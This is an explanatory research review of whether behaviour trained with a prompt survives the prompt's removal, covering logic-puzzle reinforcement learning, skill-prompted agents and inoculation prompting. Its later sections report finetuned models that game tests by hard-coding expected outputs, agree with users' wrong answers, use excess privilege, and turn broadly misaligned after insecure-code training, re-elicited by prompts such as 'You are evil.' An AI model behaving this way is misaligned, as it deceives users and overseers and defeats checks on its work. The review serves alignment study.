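# Whether behaviour trained with a prompt lasts after the prompt is removed, and whether model size decides it

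## Training with a prompt and testing without it

A large language model's output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and on its prompt, the text it receives as input. Finetuning, which is further training of an already capable model on a narrower task, changes the weights. An instruction in the prompt changes only the input, so its effect normally ends when the instruction is removed. A developer can combine the two by finetuning a model with extra text in its prompt and then using the model without that text. The behaviour learned this way sometimes lasts after the text is removed, and researchers disagree about what determines whether it does.

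Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MeRF*, ran such an experiment with logic puzzles. They finetuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, and included the scoring rules in its prompt. The rules gave 2 points for a correct solution, −1.5 for a readable but wrong one, and −2 for one that the scoring program could not parse. They added 1 point if the model put its reasoning and answer inside the requested tags, and subtracted 1 if it did not. A program scored every answer by these rules. The researchers trained the model on 4,500 puzzles, then tested it on 700 others with the scoring rules removed from the prompt.

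The rest of the prompt, including its request for tags, is almost word for word the one that Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) used in *Logic-RL*, which had no scoring rules. So only the description of the rewards, which Zhang and colleagues call a motivation, is added for training and removed for testing. This report uses the term training prompt, written c, for any text that a developer adds to the model's input during finetuning and leaves out in later use. In this experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model lost almost no performance when c was removed, while a 3-billion-parameter model lost a good deal.

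### The puzzles

Knights-and-knaves puzzles are set on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The solver has to work out who is which from a statement by each inhabitant. In a two-person example from *Logic-RL*, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. An "if and only if" claim is true when its two halves are both true or both false, so the solver only needs to try the four possible cases.

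| Zoey | Oliver | Zoey's claim | Oliver's claim | Does the case hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| knight | knight | false | false | No: two knights would be lying |
| knight | knave | true | true | No: Oliver, a knave, would be telling the truth |
| knave | knight | false | true | Yes |
| knave | knave | true | false | No: Zoey, a knave, would be telling the truth |

Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) give the general rule that a person is a knight exactly when their statement is true. A solution must satisfy this rule for everybody at once. They credit the puzzle to Raymond Smullyan's 1978 work, and they built a program that generates and solves new puzzles with two to eight people and varies how complicated the statements are.

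These puzzles suit reinforcement learning because every puzzle in the training set has one solution, which a program can check. Difficulty is also easy to control by changing the number of people. Two people allow 4 assignments of roles and eight allow 256, so random guessing would solve a quarter of the smallest puzzles and well under 1 per cent of the largest. Zhang and colleagues trained on puzzles with three to seven people, where guessing would succeed a little less than 5 per cent of the time on average, and used two-person and eight-person puzzles only for testing.

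The test puzzles have to be new. Xie, Huang and colleagues found that finetuned models could solve nearly all their training puzzles and still do poorly when a single statement was changed. The same models also improved on puzzles outside their training set, though.

### How the scores change the model

In supervised finetuning, a developer gives the model answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. For a chatbot, the score often comes from a second model trained on people's preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced that second model with a function that checks the answer, and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Examples of checks in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) include an exact match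 with a known result in mathematics and a set of tests that code must pass.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) made the approach prominent with a two-part reward for accuracy and format, and the puzzle scores above are based on that design. In ordinary RLVR, the model's input does not include the scoring rules, so the rules affect the model only through the changes that scores cause in its weights. Zhang and colleagues departed from this practice.

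Most of the studies on training prompts use an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. An older algorithm, PPO, trains an extra network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate how good a score to expect. GRPO dispenses with that network. It samples several answers to the same question and uses their average score as the expectation. Each answer i then receives an advantage:

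A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

Here r_i is the answer's score, and mean and std are the average and the standard deviation of the scores in the group.

For example, a group of four answers to one puzzle might get these scores under the rules above. One answer is correct and properly formatted, so it gets 2 + 1 = 3. Two are wrong but properly formatted, so each gets −1.5 + 1 = −0.5. The last has no usable tags and no readable answer, so it gets −2 − 1 = −3.

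- The mean is (3 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 3) / 4 = −0.25.
- The distances from the mean are 3.25, −0.25, −0.25 and −2.75.
- The average of their squares is 18.25 / 4 = 4.56, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 2.14.
- The advantages are therefore about 1.52, −0.12, −0.12 and −1.29.

GRPO now raises the probability of every token in the correct answer, lowers the probability of those in the unreadable one, and barely changes the other two. To limit the size of the step, it computes the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. With the setting Zhang and colleagues chose, an answer brings no further gain once its ratio has moved 20 per cent in the rewarded direction. A separate penalty, the KL term, keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself.

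Because the advantage is relative, a wrong answer can receive a large positive one. If the group had scored −0.5, −3, −3 and −3, the mean would be about −2.38 and the standard deviation 1.08. The well-formatted wrong answer, with its score of −0.5, would then have an advantage of 1.73, higher than that of the correct answer in the first group. Early in training, when correct solutions are rare, much of what such a model learns may be the format.

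If all four answers score −0.5, every distance from the mean is zero and so is the standard deviation, so the formula as written would divide zero by zero. Implementations avoid this by adding a tiny constant to the denominator, as *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) does, which makes every advantage zero. The model then learns nothing from the group, whether the answers are all right or all wrong. *DAPO* (2025) therefore discards questions whose sampled answers are all correct or all incorrect and samples other questions in their place. The KL term can still move the weights a little, but it carries no information about the answers, and many implementations omit it, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025).

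*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that groups of answers with equal scores are common when problems are very easy or very hard. In these cases, a training prompt can make a difference before any weights change. Suppose each group has eight answers, each scored right or wrong. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts produces at least one right answer in only about 8 per cent of its groups. If the prompt raises its success rate to one in ten, the figure becomes 57 per cent, and the algorithm has far more groups with unequal scores to learn from. This does not show whether the trained behaviour lasts after the prompt is removed.

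### Three moments at which the prompt can be present

π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and π(y | c, x) is that probability when the prompt c comes before the question. In plain prompted training, the model generates answers with c in its input, and GRPO raises π(y | c, x) for the good ones. Later users ask their questions without c, so their answers come from π(y | x). Both probabilities depend on the same weights, so changing one usually changes the other somewhat, but the training objective does not require this.

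The prompt c can be present or absent at each of three stages: when the model samples answers, when the algorithm updates the model's weights, and when someone tests the model. *DeepSeekMath* separates the first two in its comparison of training methods, treating the source of the answers and how much each answer counts in the update as separate choices. The distinction matters more with training prompts, because a developer can sample an answer with c and then train the model to give the same answer without it.

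Context distillation trains a model without a prompt, the student, to match the output probabilities of a model that has the prompt, the teacher. The two are often copies of one model. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) distinguishes an off-policy form, in which the teacher writes the answers with the prompt in its input, from an on-policy form, in which the student writes them without it. In the on-policy form, which *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes in full, the teacher only supplies target probabilities for the student's text. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) uses the same arrangement and keeps the extra context out of the student's input in both training and evaluation.

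| Method | When answers are sampled | When weights are updated | When the model is tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLVR | without c | without c | without c |
| Plain prompted training | with c | with c | without c |
| Context distillation, off-policy | with c | student without c, teacher with c | without c |
| Context distillation, on-policy | without c | student without c, teacher with c | without c |

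Of the methods in the table, only plain prompted training tests the model on something it did not practise. In both forms of context distillation, the student's input during the update already looks like the test input. The table could also include inoculation prompting, where the developer asks for an unwanted behaviour in the training prompt so that the model shows it less afterwards. In that method, the answers may come from an existing dataset, and c may be present only during the update.

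A careful test without c removes only c, the text under study, and keeps every other instruction in place. The puzzle-solving models, for example, still need instructions on where to put their answers, because a model that left out the answer tags would get no credit for sound reasoning.

### Four accuracies and two differences

Measuring the effect of c requires two models. Both start from the same point and train on the same questions for equally long, one with c and the other without it. Each model is then tested with c and without it, which gives four accuracies. In the notation below, the first position in the brackets refers to training and the second to testing, and ∅ means that c is absent.

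| | Tested with c | Tested without c |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with c | Acc(c, c) | Acc(c, ∅) |
| Trained without c | Acc(∅, c) | Acc(∅, ∅) |

Two differences between these numbers matter most:

removal gap = Acc(c, c) − Acc(c, ∅)

net benefit = Acc(c, ∅) − Acc(∅, ∅)

The removal gap compares one model with itself and measures how much of its accuracy depends on the prompt. The net benefit compares two models under the conditions of later use, so a developer would want this number when deciding whether to train with c. The sum of the two is the prompt-trained model's lead over the ordinary model when only the prompt-trained model is tested with the prompt. A researcher who reports only that lead does not show how much of it will remain once the prompt is removed.

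The two can disagree in either direction. The accuracies in this table are invented, in per cent:

| What happened | Acc(c, c) | Acc(c, ∅) | Acc(∅, c) | Acc(∅, ∅) | Removal gap | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model internalised the behaviour | 70 | 70 | 56 | 55 | 0 | +15 |
| The model never used the prompt | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| The model fails either way | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
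| The model kept part of the gain | 80 | 65 | 57 | 55 | 15 | +10 |
| The model came to depend on the prompt | 55 | 40 | 55 | 55 | 15 | −15 |

The gap is the same size in the last two rows, but training with the prompt was worthwhile in one case and harmful in the other, so the gap alone is not enough to judge whether the training helped.

The three rows with a gap of zero are easier to misread. The top row shows internalised behaviour, which the prompt helped to produce in training and the model now shows without it. This model does much better than its ordinary counterpart, with or without c. In the row below, c was irrelevant. Training had its usual effect and the model's answers never came to depend on c, so removing it made no difference. In the third row, the model's performance was already too low to fall when c was removed. A gap of zero in a weak model can therefore look like robustness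 when it is only a floor effect, especially on the hardest puzzles, where small models solve almost none.

The net benefit distinguishes the top row from the other two, and accuracy alone identifies the floor. The second row is less certain, because a net benefit of zero does not prove that the model ignored c. Both models may have learned the same skill in different ways, or the test may be so easy that both score close to 100.

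Measuring the effect of the prompt c before any finetuning helps show whether the model used it. If c already makes the wanted behaviour more frequent, it has some elicitation strength, and the claim that the model never used it becomes harder to believe. Finding no such effect is less conclusive, since a model can learn to use a prompt during training.

Acc(∅, c), the ordinary model's accuracy when tested with c, helps to interpret the removal gap because some prompts help almost any model. If adding c at the test raises the ordinary model's accuracy by 15 points, a removal gap of 15 points in the prompt-trained model is no evidence that training tied anything to the prompt. If c doesn't help the ordinary model, the same gap suggests prompt-conditional behaviour, which the model shows only when the training prompt, or something like it, is present. Someone then has to read the answers to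 tell whether the model reasons worse without the prompt or reasons as before but puts the answer where the program cannot find it, since either would lower accuracy.

Small differences can also be due to chance. At an accuracy near 50 per cent, the standard error is about 2 percentage points for a test of 700 puzzles and 5 points for 100 puzzles at one level of difficulty. This affects the removal gap less than the net benefit, because the removal gap comes from testing one model twice on the same puzzles, so some of the chance variation cancels out. The net benefit compares two training runs, each with its own random sampling, and even runs with identical settings can produce noticeably different scores. A net benefit of 3 points from a single pair of runs is therefore weak evidence that the prompt had any effect.

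## The view that larger models absorb the prompt and smaller ones depend on it

In the first version of *MeRF*, released in June 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported that their 7-billion-parameter model could do without the scoring rules but their 3-billion-parameter model could not. They attributed the difference to capacity, meaning what a model can represent and learn. On this view, a large model absorbs whatever the training prompt helped it to do, while a small one still needs the prompt. Researchers cannot measure capacity directly, so they usually use parameter count instead.

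### What the model reads during training

If a model in ordinary RLVR never samples an excellent answer that would earn 10 points, it can't learn from that reward. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that when a program does the scoring, a developer can avoid this problem by explaining the program's explicit rules in plain language to a model that follows instructions.

They put the rules in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. The list of scores follows the request for tags, and then a worked example adds up the score of a correct, properly formatted answer. The text ends with instructions to think carefully, follow the structure and consider the rules, so it encourages reasoning in general as well as describing the reward.

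For each training puzzle, the model wrote eight answers with the rules in the prompt. A comparison model received ordinary RLVR training without the rules. The test had 100 puzzles for each number of people from two to eight. All the accuracies in the paper's tables come from tests without the rules.

### Accuracy at three sizes

| Model | Before training (%) | Trained without the rules (%) | Trained with the rules (%) | Net benefit (points) |
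|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 3 | 26 | 19 | −7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13 | 51 | 63 | +12 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 27 | 72 | 83 | +11 |

Training with the rules harmed the smallest model and helped the other two. The first version of the paper gives the 3B and 7B accuracies in a table but shows the 14B run only as a graph in an appendix. The 14B numbers above come from a later version, retitled *A Simple "Motivation" Can Enhance Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models*.

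With 700 puzzles, each net benefit has a standard error of 2 to 3 points from the choice of test questions. This is too small to explain the change of sign between 3B and 7B. Variation between training runs is harder to exclude, because the table has one accuracy for each setting and no spread across repeated runs.

The 7B model gained most on hard puzzles. Its advantage over the comparison model was 10 points with three people, 19 with six and 20 with seven. It also gained 11 points on eight-person puzzles, which neither model had seen in training.

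The 14B model gained about as much as the 7B model, so the benefit did not keep growing with size. This is compatible with the capacity view, because if a 7B model is already large enough to do without the prompt, the extra size of a 14B model would not help with that.

### Putting the rules back

The 3B model's negative net benefit could mean that it depended on the rules, or that training with them produced a worse model, which might do badly with or without them. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested the prompt-trained models both ways. Their graphs show that the 3B model roughly matched its comparison model when the rules were restored, while the 7B model did almost equally well in both tests.

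If "roughly matched" means an accuracy of about 26 per cent, the 3B model had a removal gap of about 7 points, which accounts for its entire shortfall against an ordinary model. The rules also never gave the 3B model an advantage, since it only matched the ordinary model with them and did worse without them.

The 3B model depended on the prompt only partly. It started at 3 per cent, and after training with the rules it reached about 26 per cent with them and 19 per cent without. It therefore kept about 16 of the 23 points it had gained when the rules were removed, and only the other 7 depended on the prompt.

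For the 7B model, the later version supplies enough to estimate all four accuracies. Zhang and colleagues write that adding the rules at the test improved the ordinary model by 4 per cent and the prompt-trained model by 2 per cent, and that the prompt-trained model led by 27 per cent without the rules and 25 per cent with them. These have to be relative improvements. On puzzles with three to seven people, the two 7B models scored 51 and 65 per cent without the rules, and 65 is 27 per cent more than 51. The four accuracies then come out roughly as follows:

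| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, three to seven people | Tested with the rules (%) | Tested without the rules (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the rules | 66 | 65 |
| Trained without the rules | 53 | 51 |

The removal gap is about 1 point, and the net benefit is 14 points. The rules helped the ordinary model at least as much as the one that had trained with them, so there is no evidence here that training tied the 7B model's skill to the prompt. Before any finetuning, the rules did not improve accuracy. Any benefit they brought came during training, and the 7B model kept it.

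### The same comparison with supervised finetuning

The first version also has a supervised arm, in which the models learned to imitate supplied answers, with or without the rules in the input. When tested without the rules, the 3B model scored 38 per cent after training without them and 21 per cent after training with them. The 7B model scored 22 per cent after training without the rules and 31 per cent after training with them.

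This is useful support for the capacity view because the models imitated supplied answers instead of sampling their own. In reinforcement learning, the rules affect which answers a model samples, so a model that reads them also learns from different answers. Without that complication, the small model still lost 17 points by training with the rules, and the larger one still gained 9.

In the arm without rules, however, the 3B model beat the 7B model by 16 points after starting 10 points behind. Greater capacity should not make a model worse at imitating answers to logic puzzles, and the difference is far larger than chance would produce on 700 test questions, so something in the training must have caused it. The learning rate or the number of passes through the data may have suited one model better than the other, or one run may have gone badly.

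Either explanation weakens the comparison that the capacity view relies on. If tuning or luck can move accuracy by 16 points in the wrong direction, it could also account for a loss of 17 points or a gain of 9. The 7B model's gain is particularly doubtful because its starting accuracy of 22 per cent looks too low. Several runs at each size, with settings tuned for that size, would show whether the pattern is real.

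### From the removal gap to capacity

Zhang and colleagues' inference has three premises:

- The 3B model's shortfall is a removal gap, caused by the difference between its training prompt and its test prompt.
- The removal gap comes from weak generalisation, because the model cannot carry its skill over to a prompt it did not train with.
- The weak generalisation comes from too little capacity.

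Restoring the rules brought the 3B model back to the level of its comparison model. Because that test changes only the prompt, the result directly supports the claim that the shortfall is a removal gap. The evidence is still limited to a graph of a single model.

Weak generalisation redescribes the gap more than it explains it, because a model that does worse under a changed prompt has, in that respect, generalised badly, whatever the reason. To make this an explanation, someone would have to measure generalisation separately, for instance with the altered puzzles that Xie, Huang and colleagues used, and show that models which fail on those also have large removal gaps. The fall in accuracy could also have a more trivial source. The rules include a reminder that badly formatted answers lose points, and a 3B model may omit its tags more often without it. Counting the unparsable answers in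 the two tests would settle this.

The claim about capacity has the least support, because it rests on two models that differed in initial ability at the task as well as in size. The 3B model began with an average success rate of 3 per cent, so at most about 22 per cent of its groups of eight answers could contain a correct one. For the larger model, which began at 13 per cent, the limit was about 67 per cent. The 3B model therefore spent much of its early training learning from differences between badly formatted and wrong answers, and less of it learning to solve puzzles. A small model with better preparation might not have had this problem. Zhang and colleagues' later version includes a 1.5-billion-parameter model, already trained to reason, that lost little when the rules were removed. That version's conclusion refers to "models with strong generalization capabilities" and does not mention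 size.

The training objective offers another explanation. Each GRPO update samples all answers to a question under the same prompt condition. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) point out in *SKILLC* that the algorithm therefore gives the same credit to a success that depends on the prompt as to one that does not, which they call "internalization blindness". This applies to models of any size, so even the 7B model's small removal gap is a result its training allowed but did not optimise for.

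### Agents that train with written advice

Better evidence on size would come from training models of different sizes with the same method on other tasks, then testing them without the prompt. Several studies from 2026 come close to this. They train agents, which are models that act over many steps in an environment. The training prompt is a set of "skills", short pieces of written advice such as what to do before heating an object. The recurring environments are ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

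In *PATS*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) reran SkillRL training on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues had designed SkillRL to keep its library of skills in the prompt permanently. Shi and colleagues tested the trained models with and without the library, and trained ordinary GRPO models for comparison. The success rates below are averages over three training runs.

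| | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillRL, tested with skills (%) | 71.9 | 91.4 | 29.1 | 72.1 |
| SkillRL, tested without skills (%) | 47.4 | 84.8 | 41.8 | 70.1 |
| Ordinary GRPO, no skills (%) | 67.9 | 71.7 | 52.8 | 57.6 |
| Removal gap (points) | 24.5 | 6.7 | −12.7 | 2.0 |
| SkillRL without skills, minus GRPO (points) | −20.5 | +13.1 | −11.0 | +12.5 |

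The ALFWorld results closely resemble the puzzle results. When the skills are removed, the small model's score drops sharply and ends up well below an ordinary model's, while the large model's score drops slightly and stays well above. The small model's scores without skills varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 9.4 points, but a gap of 24.5 points is hard to attribute to chance.

WebShop gives much weaker support. The 1.5B model did better without the skills than with them, but the standard deviations were 13 and 23 points, so the runs provide almost no information about its removal gap. The last row of the table also needs some caution in both environments, because SkillRL begins with supervised finetuning that the GRPO models did not have. The difference between them is therefore not purely the effect of the skills.

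Even so, this is probably the best independent evidence for the view that smaller models depend more on their training prompts. It comes from a different research group, uses a different kind of task, and includes repeated runs.

The same study contains a small experiment closer to plain prompted training. Shi and colleagues trained a 1.5B model with GRPO on ALFWorld, once with ten fixed rules in the prompt and once, from the same starting model, without them. On 16 held-out tasks, the model trained with the rules succeeded 34.4 per cent of the time when it had them and 23.0 per cent when they were removed, a removal gap of 11 points. The model trained without the rules succeeded 17.7 per cent of the time, so the net benefit of training with them was 5 points. The standard error of that benefit across five random seeds is about 4.6 points, so the true effect could be negative. But the result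 shows that a large removal gap in a small model need not come with the kind of harm seen in the 3B puzzle solver.

### Small models that did not need the prompt

Changes to the training procedure seem to help small models hold the behaviour without the prompt, and they would not help much if small models lacked the capacity to do so. Shi and colleagues' own method rewrites the advice during training, adding to it while the model usually fails and trimming it once the model usually succeeds. Trained this way, their 1.5B model scored 80.7 per cent on ALFWorld without the advice and 79.1 per cent with it. A version with the same supervised start but no advice during reinforcement learning scored 73.6 per cent.

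Lu, Yao and colleagues got a similar result in *SKILL0* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5 vision-language models, which received skills and past actions as images, and withdrew the skills in stages during training. On ALFWorld, they compared this method with two variants that kept the full set of skills throughout training. When the skills were removed at test time, the models trained with the constant prompts lost 12.3 and 13.3 points, whereas the model trained with staged withdrawal gained 1.6. That model's final score, 87.9 per cent, matches that of the 3B model in the paper's main results, so the comparison appears to use a model of that size.

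Lu and colleagues tested their staged method on WebShop with and without skills, at 3B and 7B. Accuracy rose by 2.3 points at both sizes when the skills were removed, from 64.1 to 66.4 per cent in the smaller model and from 71.9 to 74.2 per cent in the larger one. With only 128 test tasks, that is too small to count as an improvement, but there is no sign that the smaller model needed its skills more.

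The strict capacity view, that a model of 1.5 or 3 billion parameters cannot store the behaviour, is therefore wrong for these tasks. A weaker version could still be true, in which a small model can work without the prompt but is less likely to learn to do so when the prompt is present throughout training. The ALFWorld results for SkillRL and the puzzle results both fit this weaker version.

Supervised studies of agents fit this view less well. *SkillCore* (2026) finetuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-72B on records of completed tasks, either keeping the skill text in the training data or removing it. Each model then continued tasks with no skill content available, and a judge compared the continuations with those of the same model before finetuning.

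| | Skill text removed, 8B | Skill text kept, 8B | Skill text removed, 72B | Skill text kept, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won against the original model (%) | 82.8 | 58.9 | 62.4 | 35.1 |
| Continuations that still invoked a skill (%) | 2.6 | 44.5 | 0.9 | 59.5 |

Keeping the skill text hurt both models, and the larger one performed worse than before finetuning. It also kept invoking skills more often than the 8B model did. In this comparison, a model nine times larger was no less dependent on the training text, which is the opposite of what would be expected under the capacity view. This doesn't prove that larger models depend more on the text, because the two models come from different generations of the Qwen family and the 72B model already invoked skills twice as often before training.

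Keeping the prompt text in the training input does not always do harm, either. *AutoMaster* (2026) describes a similar comparison in which students imitated a teacher that had worked with skill instructions. When tested without the instructions, students that had trained with them scored 2.2 to 4.0 points higher than students that had not, in all six settings. A possible reason is that the teacher's reasoning quotes its instructions, so a student that never sees them has to imitate references to text missing from its input. The effect of a training prompt would then depend on how the example answers use it, which is unrelated to the student's size. The same might apply to the puzzle models' supervised results, if their example answers mentioned the scoring rules.

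### A 4-billion-parameter agent with a shorter prompt

In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) finetuned Qwen3.5-4B, which is only slightly larger than the 3B puzzle solver, to complete computer tasks without using more authority than each task requires. An agent asked to read a bug report and suggest a fix, for example, should not edit any files. The reward combined task success with penalties for excess authority. They trained the model with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

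During training, the agent had a long prompt that described its environment and reminded it to use the least privilege necessary. Tu and Tu tested the trained agent with the full prompt, with the same prompt minus the least-privilege wording, and with a single line in place of the whole prompt. Their main measure, safe success, requires the agent to finish the task with sufficient evidence and without exceeding its authority.

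| Test prompt | Safe success before training (%) | Safe success after training (%) | Excess-authority events after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 61.65 | 97.63 | 0.73 |
| No least-privilege wording | 60.92 | 97.63 | 0.97 |
| One line | 57.95 | 97.39 | 1.46 |

The trained agent lost 0.24 points of safe success when the single line replaced the full prompt, while the untrained model lost 3.70. Tu and Tu conclude that the agent has internalised the behaviour. If so, a 4B model can internalise behaviour trained with a prompt, although the 3B puzzle solver could not. The extra billion parameters seem unlikely to explain the difference.

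But they only shortened the prompt, so even the hardest condition left the agent with some instruction. Safe success was also so close to 100 per cent that any difference between conditions would be hard to see. The rarer excess-authority events are more informative. With 1,648 test episodes per condition, their rates correspond to about 12, 16 and 24 cases, so the number doubled under the one-line prompt but remained small.

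The choice of model also matters, because Tu and Tu tested shorter prompts on only the best of the three models they trained, each with a different random seed. The three scored 85.98, 97.63 and 86.29 per cent on the same 206 tasks that Tu and Tu later used for the prompt test. The other two models had trouble with malformed commands in some unfamiliar tasks, and it is unknown whether they would have performed as well with a one-line prompt.

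It is also unclear whether the wording contributed much to the agent's restraint. Before training, removing it lowered safe success by less than 1 point, so its elicitation strength was low by this measure. The penalties in the reward could have taught the agent to avoid excess authority whether or not the prompt mentioned it. There was no comparison with an agent trained without the wording, so we can't tell how much the wording contributed or calculate a net benefit.

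The agent's restraint held up less well outside its training environment. ToolPrivBench tests whether a model chooses a higher-privilege tool when a lower-privilege one would also be enough for the task. With the default prompt, the untrained model chose excessive privilege in 45.2 per cent of cases and the trained agent in 45.0 per cent. When the prompt included an instruction to pay attention to privileges, the rates fell to 41.2 and 37.9 per cent. Training therefore made a clear difference in this unfamiliar setting only when the prompt included that instruction.

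## The view that behaviour stays tied to its training prompt

If behaviour stays tied to its training prompt, Tu and Tu's result on ToolPrivBench is typical. A model trained with a prompt would learn to do something when asked, so it would stop doing it when the prompt is removed.

The training objective permits this outcome because it rewards a success equally whether or not it depends on the prompt. A chat model has also been trained extensively to follow an instruction while it is present and stop when it is removed. If the prompt c already asks for the behaviour, the model only has to follow c more faithfully.

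Inoculation prompting relies on behaviour staying tied to its training prompt. When training data teaches a useful skill along with a bad habit, the developer asks for the habit in the training prompt. If the habit depends on that prompt, removing the prompt removes the habit and leaves the skill. Two research groups independently tested this idea with supervised finetuning and published their results in October 2025.

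### Spanish in capital letters

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tested a harmless case. They finetuned GPT-4.1 on maths word problems whose worked solutions a language model had rewritten in Spanish, all in capital letters. The finetuned model then answered unrelated chat requests in capitalised Spanish too. They repeated the finetuning with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." in every example. When tested without that prompt, the model almost never used Spanish, although every answer it had trained on was in Spanish. It still often wrote in capitals, but less often than after the first finetuning. When the training prompt was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

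They repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 2,000 examples. The table gives the percentage of answers that showed exactly one of the two traits.

| Training prompt | Capitalised English | Ordinary Spanish | Capitalised English, "Be concise." added at test | Ordinary Spanish, "Be concise." added at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| "You always respond in Spanish." | 35 | 4 | 75 | 0 |
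| "You always speak in all-caps." | 0 | 100 | 0 | 96 |

The model in the top row scores close to zero because it learned both traits and usually showed them together. Asking for capitals during training stopped the model from using them later. Asking for Spanish worked less well with the standard test prompt, where only 35 per cent of the answers were capitalised English. Adding "Be concise." to the test prompt raised the share to 75 per cent, so the measured effect depends a good deal on the prompt's wording.

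In another experiment, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Ordinary finetuning produced a model that answered in Spanish about 60 per cent of the time and in French about 40 per cent. When Tan and colleagues added the request for Spanish to the Spanish half only, the model reliably answered in French.

These results support a narrower claim than the one at the start of this section. The model learned to write in Spanish and in capital letters from the same answers, under the same prompt, and removing the prompt mainly removed the trait it described. If changing the prompt between training and test were enough to remove a trait, both would have disappeared.

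### Insecure code without the malice

Tan and colleagues next studied emergent misalignment, in which a model finetuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues had discovered it when models trained on insecure code praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. Tan and colleagues used that insecure code, a dataset of low-stakes cheating on tasks, and a new dataset of odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They trained GPT-4.1 on each dataset with and without the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." They then asked eight open questions, 100 times each, and used a judge model to rate the answers.

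When tested without the prompt, the inoculated models gave far fewer misaligned answers than the ordinary finetuned ones, but still gave them very occasionally. The method also worked on GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. However, the inoculated models still wrote insecure code, cheated on low-stakes tasks and expressed unpopular tastes without the prompt. Tan and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompt described general malice and did not mention the narrow behaviour.

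The prompt's wording had to fit the behaviour to reduce misalignment. A longer prompt, which told the model that its code often contained a subtle error, also reduced misalignment from insecure code. A nearly identical prompt that didn't mention errors did not, and neither did a meaningless trigger string. Among the prompts that fit, "You are malicious." nearly eliminated misaligned answers, while "You are evil." had much less effect.

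### Four kinds of bad training data

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, took the method's name from Daniel Tan after learning of his group's work. They tested the method on smaller, openly available models and measured its effect on both the useful skill and the bad habit.

| Model | Bad habit in the training answers | Example of a training prompt | Result without the prompt |
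|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B base | Code that simply returns the value the visible test expects | "Your code should only work on the provided test case" | More correct solutions, less cheating |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Higher ratings for restaurant reviews that mention ambiance | "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." | Most of the lost accuracy recovered |
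| Gemma 2B Instruct | Agreement with whatever solution the user proposes | "Behave as if the above solution is correct." | Less agreement with wrong solutions, usually slightly worse arithmetic |
| Qwen2-7B base | Rude replies to Reddit posts | "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post" | Less harassment, slightly more persuasive replies |

In the coding experiment, every training answer was a cheat. Even so, two of the four inoculation prompts produced models that solved more problems correctly than the starting model. Wichers and colleagues think the cheating answers still taught them to follow instructions and write valid Python. When half of the training answers were honest, all four prompts produced models that did better than the starting model.

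The researchers also compared inoculation with the reverse approach, training with a neutral prompt and adding a warning at the test. All four coding prompts did better than the reverse approach. Training prompts unrelated to cheating, such as an instruction not to write in C#, did much worse than prompts about cheating.

In the arithmetic experiment, the user's proposed solution was always right during training, so the model learned to agree with users. Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" in the prompt shown above made the prompt much less effective. Training with prompts that asked the model to praise the user made it praise people less afterwards, but it still agreed with their mistakes. As in the Spanish experiment, the effect was limited to what the prompt described.

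The researchers also trained models on clean data with the inoculation prompts left in. The prompts asked the models to cheat or to insult people, but the answers in the training data did neither. When tested without the prompts, these models did about as well at their tasks as models trained normally. A useful skill can therefore remain after the removal of a prompt that had little to do with it. Instruction-following got worse in the Reddit experiment but not in the coding one.

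The tie may weaken as training continues. In preliminary coding and Reddit experiments, inoculation seemed to become less effective with more training steps. Wichers and colleagues suspect that training gradually overrides the model's original understanding of the prompt. If they are right, a behaviour could stay tied to its prompt after a short finetuning run but not after a longer one.

### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

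Tan and colleagues found that a model can learn a behaviour and still rarely show it without the prompt. Their inoculated insecure-code models behaved well with no system prompt, or with one asking them to be helpful, honest and harmless. They often behaved badly when the system prompt was "You are evil." Both "You write insecure code." and, surprisingly, "You write secure code." also led to some misaligned answers to questions that had nothing to do with code.

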